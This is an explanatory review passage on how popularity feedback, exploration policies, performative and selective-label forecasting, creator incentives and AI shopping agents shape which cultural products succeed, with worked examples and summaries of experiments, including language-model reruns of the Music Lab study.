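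The good result for "liked by similar users" probably wouldn't hold on a real platform. The reactions were random, so they contained no shared tastes for the rule to use, and it spread exposure almost at random. Several systems based on similar users' choices concentrated purchases in the Amazon simulations. Morini and colleagues also left out people's tendency to click on items at the top of a list. Including it would probably make the results of popularity ranking even more unequal.

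### Reserving exposure for new work

New items have no past responses, so a ranking based on responses may never show them. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that reserves some exposure for new items, which compete for it only with one another. Dividing this exposure equally would waste much of it, because some items would find an audience anyway and others would fail even with a full share. The system therefore predicts how much exposure each item needs before the main recommender will start recommending it. Items that look hopeless get less, but they still get some in case the prediction is wrong. Google now uses the system, and Wang and colleagues report that it moved exposure towards less popular items.

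The amount of exposure involved can be large. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a system on the video platform Kwai that picks 200 potential viewers for each new video. Kwai receives more than 4 million uploads a day and has somewhat over 100 million users, so this comes to as many as eight new videos per user per day.

*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest, a platform where people save and share images, has increased views of new content by 350% through changes made since 2024. To find out whether this was worthwhile, the researchers showed one group of users only content from before the test began. The other group could also see new content, but the researchers removed an equal amount of material at random so that both groups had collections of the same size. New content reduced engagement at first, but it later led more users to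 stay, which outweighed the early loss. This is good evidence that showing new content can benefit a platform overall, although it doesn't show whether the best new images became the most popular.

Too much exploration wastes people's time. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how the games platform Roblox tests new thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise a game. A common method gives each new thumbnail an assumed 50% chance of success, far above the usual rate, so it shows bad ones too often. In a 20-day live experiment, a lower starting assumption reduced wasted views by 21% and raised the rate at which people went on to play properly by up to 0.20%. Some of this gain may have come from keeping the data on existing thumbnails, which the old system discarded whenever a new one arrived.

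A temporary boost can also have lasting effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos and learned this from their responses to the clips. If so, the campaign revealed demand that the platform's ordinary data had not shown. The extra viewing is little evidence that users were better off, though, because the clips were meant to get them to sleep.

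### Who gains from predictability

A platform could make success perfectly predictable by always listing the same song first, whatever its quality. Measure and optimize ranks songs on better grounds, but it still helps some people at others' expense. The seller gets more downloads, and listeners waste less time on songs they don't want. The maker of the best song gains the most. In Van Hentenryck and colleagues' model, a song that 50% of listeners would download takes the whole market in the long run from one that 49% would download. Musicians whose songs are almost as good might prefer a market where success depends more on chance.

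The platform also learns what will succeed before anyone else does, because it knows the ranking rule and sees the conversion rates. A record label may know neither. A song has no conversion rate until people have tried it, so a label can't use the ranking rule to decide which song to record.

Guaranteeing creators a minimum share of exposure can help those whom a ranking would drive away, but it also protects poor work. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example with three creators who are likely to leave if they get less than about 10% of the exposure. The first has broad appeal and gets 95%. The second makes something that a minority of users values highly, but gets only 5% and will almost certainly leave. A guaranteed minimum would keep the second creator, but it would also force users to see the third creator's work, which nobody likes.

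A platform's rule for promoting new work may also change how hard creators work. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models a platform that shows new work to a few test viewers and promotes it if enough of them respond. With ten viewers, suppose extra effort would raise each one's chance of liking a video from 30% to 40%. If promotion requires only one like, the effort raises the chance of promotion from 97% to 99%. If it requires nine, the chance stays below 0.2% either way. If it requires four, the chance rises from 35% to 62%. Of these three thresholds, only four likes gives the creator much reason to make a better video.

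## What happens when forecasts decide what gets made?

A platform's rule for promoting new videos can change how much effort creators put into them. Publishers and studios use forecasts earlier, to decide whether to make a work and how much to spend on it. A publisher that expects a book to sell well prints more copies, advertises more and pays for better display in shops. All this raises sales, so the forecast helps produce the figures that people later use to judge it. If the publisher expects the book to fail, it may turn the book down, leaving no sales figures to judge the forecast by.

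### Forecasts that affect their own results

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose that a book's sales, in thousands of copies, follow this rule:

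sales = 10 + forecast / 2

Suppose a book would sell 10,000 copies without promotion. The publisher bases its promotion budget on its sales forecast, and the promotion adds one sale for every two copies forecast. If the publisher forecasts 10,000 sales, the book sells 15,000. The publisher then forecasts 15,000 for the next book of the same kind, which sells 17,500. The forecasts continue to rise toward 20,000, where forecast and sales match because 10,000 + 20,000/2 = 20,000. The forecast is then exactly right, but half of the sales come from the promotion it prompted.

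Forecasts can also reduce the outcome they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of this research, give the example of a traffic service that reports a clear road, which drivers then fill. In publishing, rivals who hear that a genre will boom may bring out similar books and take some of the sales. Suppose that sales are then 30 minus half the forecast:

| Round | Forecast with promotion | Sales | Forecast with rivals | Sales |
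|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 21.3 | 19.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Both publishers end up forecasting sales of 20,000 copies and being right every time. But a forecast of zero would have led to sales of 10,000 in the first market and 30,000 in the second. The publishers can't learn about this difference from later records, because the forecast no longer changes. They could learn about it by using a forecast of 10,000 for a few randomly chosen books, which would sell about 15,000 copies each in the first market and 25,000 in the second.

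The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that forecasts of this kind could not work, since publishing them changes what happens. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. If the outcome lies within fixed limits and changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after people hear it. Repeated retraining doesn't always find such a forecast. It does in the book example because each extra copy in the forecast adds less than one sale. If each added a whole sale, the forecast would rise by 10,000 with every retraining, at least until promotion stopped working.

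### A forecast can be right without being the best

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish between stable and optimal forecasts. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would fit the results it produces better, so retraining on those results leaves it unchanged. A forecast is optimal if it has the smallest average error when each possible forecast is judged on the results it would itself produce.

In the promotion example, 20,000 is stable. It is also optimal if the random part of sales is the same size whatever the forecast. But hits are usually less predictable than ordinary books, so suppose that the standard deviation of sales is half the forecast. The average squared error of a forecast f is then

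(10 − f/2)² + (f/2)²

where the first part comes from being wrong on average and the second from chance. At the stable forecast of 20 this is 0 + 100 = 100. At 10 it is only 25 + 25 = 50, which is the lowest possible value. The optimal forecast is therefore 10,000, although the book will sell 15,000 on average. It scores better because it leads to less promotion, which keeps the book small and its sales easier to predict.

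An analyst whose bonus depends on keeping forecast errors small would have a reason to give this low forecast, even though the publisher would lose 5,000 sales. A forecaster can reduce errors by understanding the market better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or, like this analyst, by pushing the market towards outcomes that are easier to forecast, which they call steering.

Forecasters who influence the outcome can also score better by exaggerating. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias moves towards the forecast. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point, the stable forecast is about 77%, which matches the coin's actual chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 90%, although the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time, because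 the overconfident forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Calibration, or being right on average, is thus a weak test of forecasts that people act on. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always achieve calibration, however the forecasts affect the outcome, but that the resulting forecasts may be useless. In his example, the forecast determines the chance of success, which is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average but does no better than guessing, while one who always forecasts a 0% chance is wrong only 1% of the time.

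A studio that expects a film to flop and therefore doesn't market it will usually be right, but that is little evidence about the film itself, because the lack of marketing makes a flop more likely.

### Books that nobody published

A rejected manuscript has no sales, so a publisher never finds out whether the rejection was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court can't observe whether the defendant would have offended while on bail.

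This makes some mistakes much harder to correct than others. Suppose a publisher takes books of a given type only if its model predicts that at least 10% will succeed:

| | Model too optimistic | Model too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 5% | 15% |
| Model's estimate | 15% | 5% |
| Decision on 100 manuscripts | Publish all | Reject all |
| Successes the publisher sees | About 5 | None, because there are no sales |
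| Estimate after retraining | About 5% | Still 5% |

A publisher discovers it was too optimistic when a book it published sells poorly, but nothing corrects its pessimism about the books it rejected. Its record for published books may look excellent even if it rejected others that would have sold well. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research on lending in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented an algorithm's accuracy for all applicants.

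Luck can make a publisher too pessimistic about a type of book. If 15% of books of that type would succeed, a publisher that tries ten of them has about a 20% chance of seeing no successes. It may then give up on the type for good and never discover its mistake. If only 5% would succeed but the first few do well by chance, the publisher keeps publishing them and soon learns that it was wrong. So the more success depends on chance, the more good types of work a publisher will abandon after a small trial.

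Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can lead a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow, even if the forecasts have no effect on outcomes. In their example, a lender has two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay a loan. The lender's model is so simple that it can raise the predicted chance of repayment for one group only by lowering it for the other. The lender starts by lending to the smaller group, a tenth of the applicants, and they all repay. Retraining on those repayments raises the prediction for that group and further lowers it for the other nine tenths. A more flexible model wouldn't have to lower its prediction for the larger group, but it would still have no data about them.

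Competition offers some protection against mistaken rejections. Eight publishers rejected Harry Potter, and they learned of their mistake because another publisher accepted it. Competition helps less if every publisher buys the same forecasting tool, since they will then tend to reject the same books.

A publisher can also accept some works because it is unsure about them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested this idea on job applications to a large American company. A conventional algorithm picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired after an interview. An exploring algorithm picked applicants using the highest plausible estimate of that chance, which favours people unlike those the company already knows about.

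| Who chose the interviewees | Share eventually hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring algorithm did much better than the recruiters and only a little worse than the conventional one, while choosing a far more varied group. The company didn't use either algorithm, so Li and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened to applicants who weren't interviewed, by giving more weight to similar applicants who were. "Hired" also means only that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it, not that the applicant did the job well.

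Trying options with poor forecasts is cheaper in hiring than in publishing, because interviewing someone costs far less than publishing a book. Platforms can try such options more easily. Google's system for new items, for example, gives some exposure even to items it predicts will fail, so Google can find out which predictions were wrong.

### Making pictures with and without popularity counts

Visitors to Music Lab could choose among songs but couldn't make new ones. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied people doing both. They recruited 1,008 Americans online and ran 128 separate markets, or chains, each starting with one picture made of a 16-by-16 grid of black or white squares.

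Each chain ran for 60 generations, with one participant per generation. Each participant saw up to 12 of the latest pictures, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 squares and added the result to the market. The researchers told participants to try to make pictures that later participants would choose. In half the chains, participants also saw how many times earlier participants had chosen each picture. Each chain with counts was paired with one without counts that began with the same picture. The chains produced 7,680 pictures.

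The counts made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient was 0.61 without them and 0.69 with them, an increase very close to the 0.077 that Epstein and colleagues found for invented animals. The counts also reduced diversity on three measures, which were the pictures' ancestry, the number of squares that differed, and what the pictures represented according to an AI vision model. Chains with counts moved more slowly to new kinds of picture, so the starting picture influenced them for longer.

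People also made more cautious changes when they could see the counts. A separate group of 372 people sorted the edits into five kinds:

| Kind of edit | Odds ratio, with counts against without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the picture into something different | 0.84 | 0.73 to 0.96 |
| Extending an existing pattern | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.36 |
| Removing a feature | 0.82 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

The other two kinds of edit were adding a feature and making minor refinements. An odds ratio of 0.84 is a modest effect. If 30% of edits had turned the picture into something different without counts, about 26% would have with counts.

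Another 486 people, who took no part in the markets, rated the pictures for appeal, beauty and creativity. Over the first 48 generations, the pictures from chains with counts scored lower for beauty (p = 0.002) and creativity (p < 0.001), while the difference in appeal was small. In the last 12 generations the gap narrowed and may have reversed for appeal and beauty, though the evidence for a reversal is weak (p = 0.14 for both).

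Gautheron and colleagues suggest why counts might eventually help. In a simple model, a picture is a row of switches, and its quality is the number that are on. Big random changes improve a poor picture quickly. But if 90 of 100 switches are already on, nine out of ten random changes make the picture worse, so people who change less do better. If they also build on popular pictures, they are less likely to lose a good design. The data partly fit this explanation, because edits in the chains without counts improved the pictures more at first, and less later, than edits in the chains with counts.

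The researchers also estimated how often people chose a picture for its merits, for its popularity or at random. When people saw the counts, choosing by popularity mostly replaced choosing at random, and the share of choices based on merit hardly changed.

The experiment can't show exactly why people edited more cautiously. The counts may have discouraged bold changes directly or led people to start from pictures that invited smaller ones. Participants also never learned how their own pictures did, whereas a musician can watch one song fail and try something else. The people who chose the pictures were makers looking for something to edit, so the counts measured what other makers found useful rather than what an audience enjoyed.

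### When creators compete for an algorithm's favour

Creators on a platform need the recommendation system to show their work, and some change the work to suit it. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 warning from the head of BuzzFeed that a Facebook update was promoting junk and divisive content. The same update led to more negative political messages in Poland. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) cites a report that musicians changed the length and structure of songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payment rules.

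Whether such competition makes everything alike depends on the market. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, each creator chooses both the genre and the quality of a work, and the platform shows each user the work that suits them best. Take two equally large audiences, one that cares only about drama and one that cares only about comedy. A film that scores 1 on drama and 0 on comedy costs one unit. If a film scores 1 on both, its cost is

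2^(β/2)

where β measures how steeply costs rise with quality. Two separate films would cost two units. With β = 1, one film for both audiences costs only 1.4 units, so creators all make the same mixture. With β = 4 it costs four units, and they specialise. The change comes at β = 2, however many creators there are.

This threshold rises as the audiences' tastes become more similar, and is 4 when their similarity is one half on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone wants the same thing, creators never specialise. Specialists can make a profit, but creators who all make the same genre earn none, because they compete away the gains by spending more on quality.

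Hron and colleagues leave out production costs and vary how widely the platform spreads exposure. They find that more exploration makes works more alike, which is surprising since platforms often explore in order to help unusual work. In their model, a work's chance of exposure is proportional to

e^(score / τ)

where the score says how well it matches the user, and a larger τ means more exploration. Suppose there are ten creators and two equally large audiences. A general work scores 0.71 with both audiences, while a specialised one scores 1 with one and 0 with the other. If nine creators make general works, the tenth gets these shares of all exposure:

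| Exploration | Tenth creator also makes a general work | Tenth creator specialises |
|---|---|---|
| Low (τ = 0.1) | 10% | 34% |
| High (τ = 1) | 10% | 9% |

The specialist wins most of one audience when the platform explores little. If the platform explores a lot, it keeps showing that audience other works too, so the specialist gains little from a perfect match and loses more with the other audience. This applies to exploration that spreads exposure widely. A platform that looks for the right audience for each new work might have the opposite effect.

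Both models assume that creators know what the platform rewards, but in practice creators often have to guess. *Driving the Herd* (2021) describes earlier research in which website publishers who don't know a search engine's ranking rule do best by imitating pages that have ranked highly. Imitation can spread good ideas. But neither model includes social influence, and if luck helped decide which of several good songs took the lead, musicians who imitate the winner will also copy features that had nothing to do with its success. A forecasting model trained on past hits would favour the same features, and the imitations would then seem to confirm that the public wanted them.

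A platform can encourage variety by using its recommendation scores to reward works that differ from one another. *Performative Recommendation* (2023) points out that showing users a more varied selection doesn't by itself change what creators make. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) models creators who choose between trends and niches, and concludes that a platform should smooth its estimates of users' tastes less than it would if creators didn't react. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok's recommendations became more individual over time and did not converge on trending videos. That gives creators some reason to serve a niche, though the finding concerns what users saw, not what creators made.

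Generative AI lowers the cost of making something, which could change these results. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) simulates a platform where creators use AI to avoid the cost of making things by hand. The platform appears to fill up with AI-generated work unless it pays creators to make things themselves. The researchers chose the costs and payments, so the simulation shows how this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

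### Attention as a reason to create

Popularity can also encourage people to make more. Srinivasan (2023) studied two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok, and found that people whose posts went viral more than doubled their output for a month. In a field experiment by Huang and Narayanan (2020) on an art-sharing network, users posted more creative work when they were given more attention and recognition. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes an experiment in which Twitter showed some users' posts more often, and users differed widely in how they responded.

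Feedback also tells creators what people like. A comedian who keeps the jokes that got laughs will probably have a better act next year, even if some of the laughter was contagious. The extra 10,000 readers in the promotion example may be glad the publisher told them about the book. A forecast that raises sales is harmful only if spending the money on promoting another book would have done more good, and the publisher can't learn that from the sales of the book it promoted.

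Seeing other people's success may lead people to produce less, the opposite of the effect of their own success. Chan's *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* describes an experiment in which a very large video platform stopped recommending some of its most popular creators to a randomly chosen group of users. Those users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more videos. A platform that judged its recommendations only by viewing time would have counted this as a failure. However, the experiment measured the number of new videos, many of which may have interested hardly anyone.

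### What studios and software companies say they are doing

Film companies have begun to talk about using AI when they choose and develop projects, but most of what they have made public is plans and sales claims. Zazoom's *Cinema* (2026), a news item from June, reports the announcement of Quilty, software that combines several AI models to estimate a film's success from its script. Predicting success before release has proved difficult, and the announcement is not evidence that Quilty can do it.

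Another product, Screenburn, helps write the scripts. Its founders promise top-level scripts within hours and, in C21Media's *Writing ‘due an AI update’ say co-creators of AI screenwriting tool Screenburn* (2026), say that writers should embrace it. More than 600 writers and five studios that make microdramas, serials in very short episodes, tried a test version. The screenwriting blogger Myers (2026), in *AI-AI-GO!*, calls this a tiny number of writers compared with the 21,000 members of the American writers' unions. He adds that microdramas are known for formulaic stories with a cliffhanger every two minutes, so their makers are natural customers. The number of users shows that people are curious about the tool, but not that they produced any of its scripts or that audiences liked the results.

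It has been just as hard to tell whether larger companies rely on AI scores to choose films. *AI Has Already Impacted How Creatives Are Pitching Films* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the head of FoxNXT, a part of Fox Entertainment, said AI had already affected how people pitch films. A better-looking pitch may well influence which films get made, but that is different from a studio relying on an AI score.

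David Ellison, the head of Skydance, says that AI can let a studio test 15 to 20 versions of a film, according to *David Ellison's AI Plan* (Barmack, 2026). Barmack expects the company, which has $80 billion of debt, to use AI in its back office first.

If versions became cheap enough to make, a studio could test many of them and see how people responded to those it later rejected, which could partly fill the gap in the record. But the best of many test scores exaggerates how good that version is. Suppose a studio shows 20 equally good versions to different groups of 100 people, and each version would appeal to half of all viewers. Chance alone would give the top version a score of about 59% on average. The studio would need to test that version again on new viewers to get a fair estimate.

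Even a fair test, like a panel of simulated consumers, could help a studio avoid a bad ending but couldn't predict whether the film would get an early lead. It also wouldn't show whether the studio had been right to drop the other scripts before making any version of them.

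## What changes when AI agents do the choosing?

Whether a product gets an early lead depends on what its first customers choose and how many later customers follow them. Some of those customers now have software choose for them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes AI assistants, which suggest products and leave the choice to the shopper, from AI agents, which pick one product and ask only for approval to buy it. Amazon's Buy for Me, for example, can complete a purchase from another company's shop. Adobe figures cited in the paper show that visits to American retail websites from AI tools rose almost eightfold between the 2024 and 2025 holiday seasons, though from a low level.

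Shopping agents may vary less in their tastes than people do, because a million of them may be copies of one language model. If the copies favor the same products, anyone who can query the model can find out beforehand what they will choose, which makes success easier to predict. But if the agents also imitate the choices they see, success may depend on the first few agents' choices even more than it depends on early choices among people.

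### Copies of one model

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 language models tasks such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Even with no reward for agreeing, two copies of the same model gave the same answer more often than two people did. When the researchers rewarded matching answers, copies matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When they rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairing different models, or giving the copies different personas, reduced agreement.

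Shopping agents can show the same uniformity. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked three models to buy something suitable for a typical person from a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time. Some stapler brands got no sales. But the favourites differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Market shares also shifted substantially when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, although the products were the same. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) likewise suggests that demand from agents may be more uniform than demand from people, but unstable when models change.

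In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated fifty companies whose AI agents hired road hauliers every day for a month. On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 GPT agents chose the same one of twenty hauliers, and agents built on Claude and Gemini also chose it more often than any other haulier. Demand then spread out because that haulier ran out of capacity and raised its price. A music market would lack this check on popularity, because songs can't run out.

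### What sways a shopping agent

Allouah and colleagues also randomly varied the products' positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The next table shows how likely an agent is to choose a product after one change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time. The figures in the first and last rows come from applying the researchers' fitted formula.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
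|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes another study in which agents favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

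If every purchase led to a review, the number of reviews would act as a popularity count. In the formula, a product's pull on the agent is proportional to

(number of reviews)^b

where b is 0.42 for Claude, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Gemini. With b = 1, two equally attractive products would behave like the Pólya urn. With b below 1, a lead that began by chance shrinks, and if one product is r times as attractive as the other in every other respect, their sales settle at a ratio of

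r^(1 / (1 − b))

A product that is twice as attractive as another, apart from its reviews, would end up with about 3 times the sales under Claude, 4 times under Gemini and 14 times under GPT-4.1. Reviews would therefore magnify the model's preferences, and the same product would eventually win in every world, though this could take a long time. With GPT-4.1, the number of reviews would have to grow about 14-fold to halve a small lead gained by chance.

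A label that goes to the current leader is more likely to preserve a lead gained by luck. By the formula, GPT-4.1 would choose the "Overall Pick" over an otherwise equal product 69% of the time, Claude 74% and Gemini 87%. If a shop gave this label to its best seller, the first product to get it could keep it even against a rival that was otherwise twice as attractive. Such a jump in support makes lock-in possible. This calculation goes beyond the data, since the agents in the experiment never saw a label that followed sales.

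Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of popularity claims on an AI agent's choices in terms of money. They added a one-sentence popularity claim to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time.

| Sentence added | Price increase it offset, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% |
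| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% |

For GPT-4o, the big jump came when the sentence first called the product the best-selling model. The same sentence also raised the stated number of customers tenfold, so it's impossible to tell from the experiment which change mattered. The figures also depend on how sensitive each model is to price. Claude Sonnet's are low partly because it rarely accepted a higher price for anything.

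AI agents respond to many of the same things as people, but not to the same degree. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares how 17 models and 30 people chose from the same 50 pairs of products. A higher rating increased the chance that people chose a product by 5 percentage points, an effect that could have been due to luck, and increased it by more than 30 points for 14 of the models. Short messages such as "This product is a best seller!" or an offer of free shipping increased the chance by 10 points for people, 13 for GPT-5 and 37 for Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several models. These results are a good reason not to use shopping agents as stand-ins for human shoppers.

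### Music Lab with language models

None of these shopping experiments let one agent's choice change what the next agent saw. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) allowed this by rerunning Music Lab with 13 language models. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other eight were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next 80B.

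Each model had 17 worlds, and all the agents in a world used the same model. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, they saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles in random order. In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, the most recommended songs came first. Across all the models, there were 168,480 agents. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music. The agent picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four songs to recommend.

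The averages below are for strong influence. The human figures for unpredictability (U) come from Borghesi and Bouchaud, and those for reasoning models are calculated from the averages that Hashemi and colleagues report.

| | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Gini coefficient, strong influence | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
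| Unpredictability, independent | 0.0045 | 0.0026 | 0.0029 |
| Unpredictability, strong influence | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.029 |

Even without seeing any counts, agents concentrated on a few songs much more than people did, and two independent halves of the same population agreed closely. Shared leanings would produce both results. Showing the counts made the worlds diverge. Under weak influence, success was less predictable for all 13 models than for people. Under strong influence, it was slightly more predictable for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for people, and less predictable for the other ten.

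Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to herd less. All 13 models are older than today's best, so today's best may herd less on a task like this. But the association doesn't show that ability is the cause, and even the better models did not reliably correct early mistakes. Among people, later choices matched quality better than earlier ones in 15 of 16 worlds. Among agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was near zero, though a longer run might have shown a recovery.

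The researchers list six differences from the human experiment:

- The songs were new ones made with the AI music generator Suno, so that no model could have met them in training.
- Agents read lyrics instead of hearing music.
- They recommended songs instead of downloading them.
- They had to pick exactly four songs, while people could try as many as they liked.
- The weak-influence worlds used a list instead of a grid.
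- Both kinds of influence world shared one independent baseline, while each human experiment had its own.

The change from downloading to recommending may matter most. People downloading a song need only please themselves, but an agent recommending one to others has good reason to consider what others recommended. Hashemi and colleagues accept that only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the gap comes from the design. People also strongly favoured the top of the list even when its order was random, and most of the models did not, so position probably explains more of the human result under strong influence, which would narrow the gap.

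The researchers didn't test a remedy as such, but two of their checks are relevant to finding one. Making the non-reasoning models' answers less random didn't reduce herding. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut average unpredictability only from 0.024 to 0.020, although it brought market shares considerably closer to those in the independent world.

### Conventions among agents

Agents can also settle on a shared choice without seeing how many others have made each choice. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired up 24 agents at random. Each agent in a pair named a letter from a list of ten, gained points if the two letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five rounds, yet whole populations came to use one letter.

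When the list was the full alphabet, A always won, because nearly every agent began with it. A forecaster could have predicted this by asking a single agent. When the list was ten letters that didn't include A, different letters won in different runs, though some won far more often than others. For two of the four models, agents at first showed no detectable preference among these ten, so asking one agent would not have helped predict the winner. The preference appeared only after agents remembered a few successes and failures. To estimate each letter's chances, a forecaster would have had to simulate the whole population many times.

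Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, assigned personas from either Los Angeles or Kerala, India, to agents built on Gemma 3. The agents chose a colour for a social media banner and a way to order coffee, and saw one another's choices on simulated dates. More than 70% of the Kerala agents' banner choices were green, and social contact raised that share. The Los Angeles agents chose a wider range of colours, and contact moved them towards green and away from violet. The Los Angeles agents mostly ordered their coffee black or with oat milk, while the Kerala agents ordered it with cow's milk.

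Cross and colleagues call these conventions path-dependent, but the two populations had different leanings from the start. The difference between their conventions is therefore better evidence that contact among agents amplifies existing leanings than that chance determines which convention wins. Their simulated market is more relevant to the role of chance, because the most expensive status good wasn't always the same in ten runs with Los Angeles agents. No matched group of people took part, so the results are evidence about agents, not about the residents of either place.

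### What querying the model can reveal

With the Music Lab rerun, we can directly compare shared leanings and copying. Squaring the correlations that Hashemi and colleagues report gives the R² of two simple forecasts of market share under strong influence. One uses the choices of agents that saw no counts, which anyone with access to the model could collect before release. The other uses the choices of the first 30 agents in a world to predict those of the rest.

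| Population | R² from independent choices | R² from the first 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 | 0.996 |

For the three most capable models, querying the model beforehand would have forecast the outcome better than polling independent listeners did for people. For the weakest model, querying would have been almost useless, and the first 30 agents determined nearly all of the outcome. The comparison with people is rough because each person downloaded few songs, so the shares for people are noisier. The last column also overstates copying, because if agents share preferences, the first 30 will resemble the rest even when nobody copies.

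Copying also seems to matter less when agents have better information. In the freight simulation, agents could compare prices and reliability, and showing them each haulier's popularity had no clear effect. The song agents, by contrast, had only the titles of 48 songs to go on when they picked which lyrics to read.

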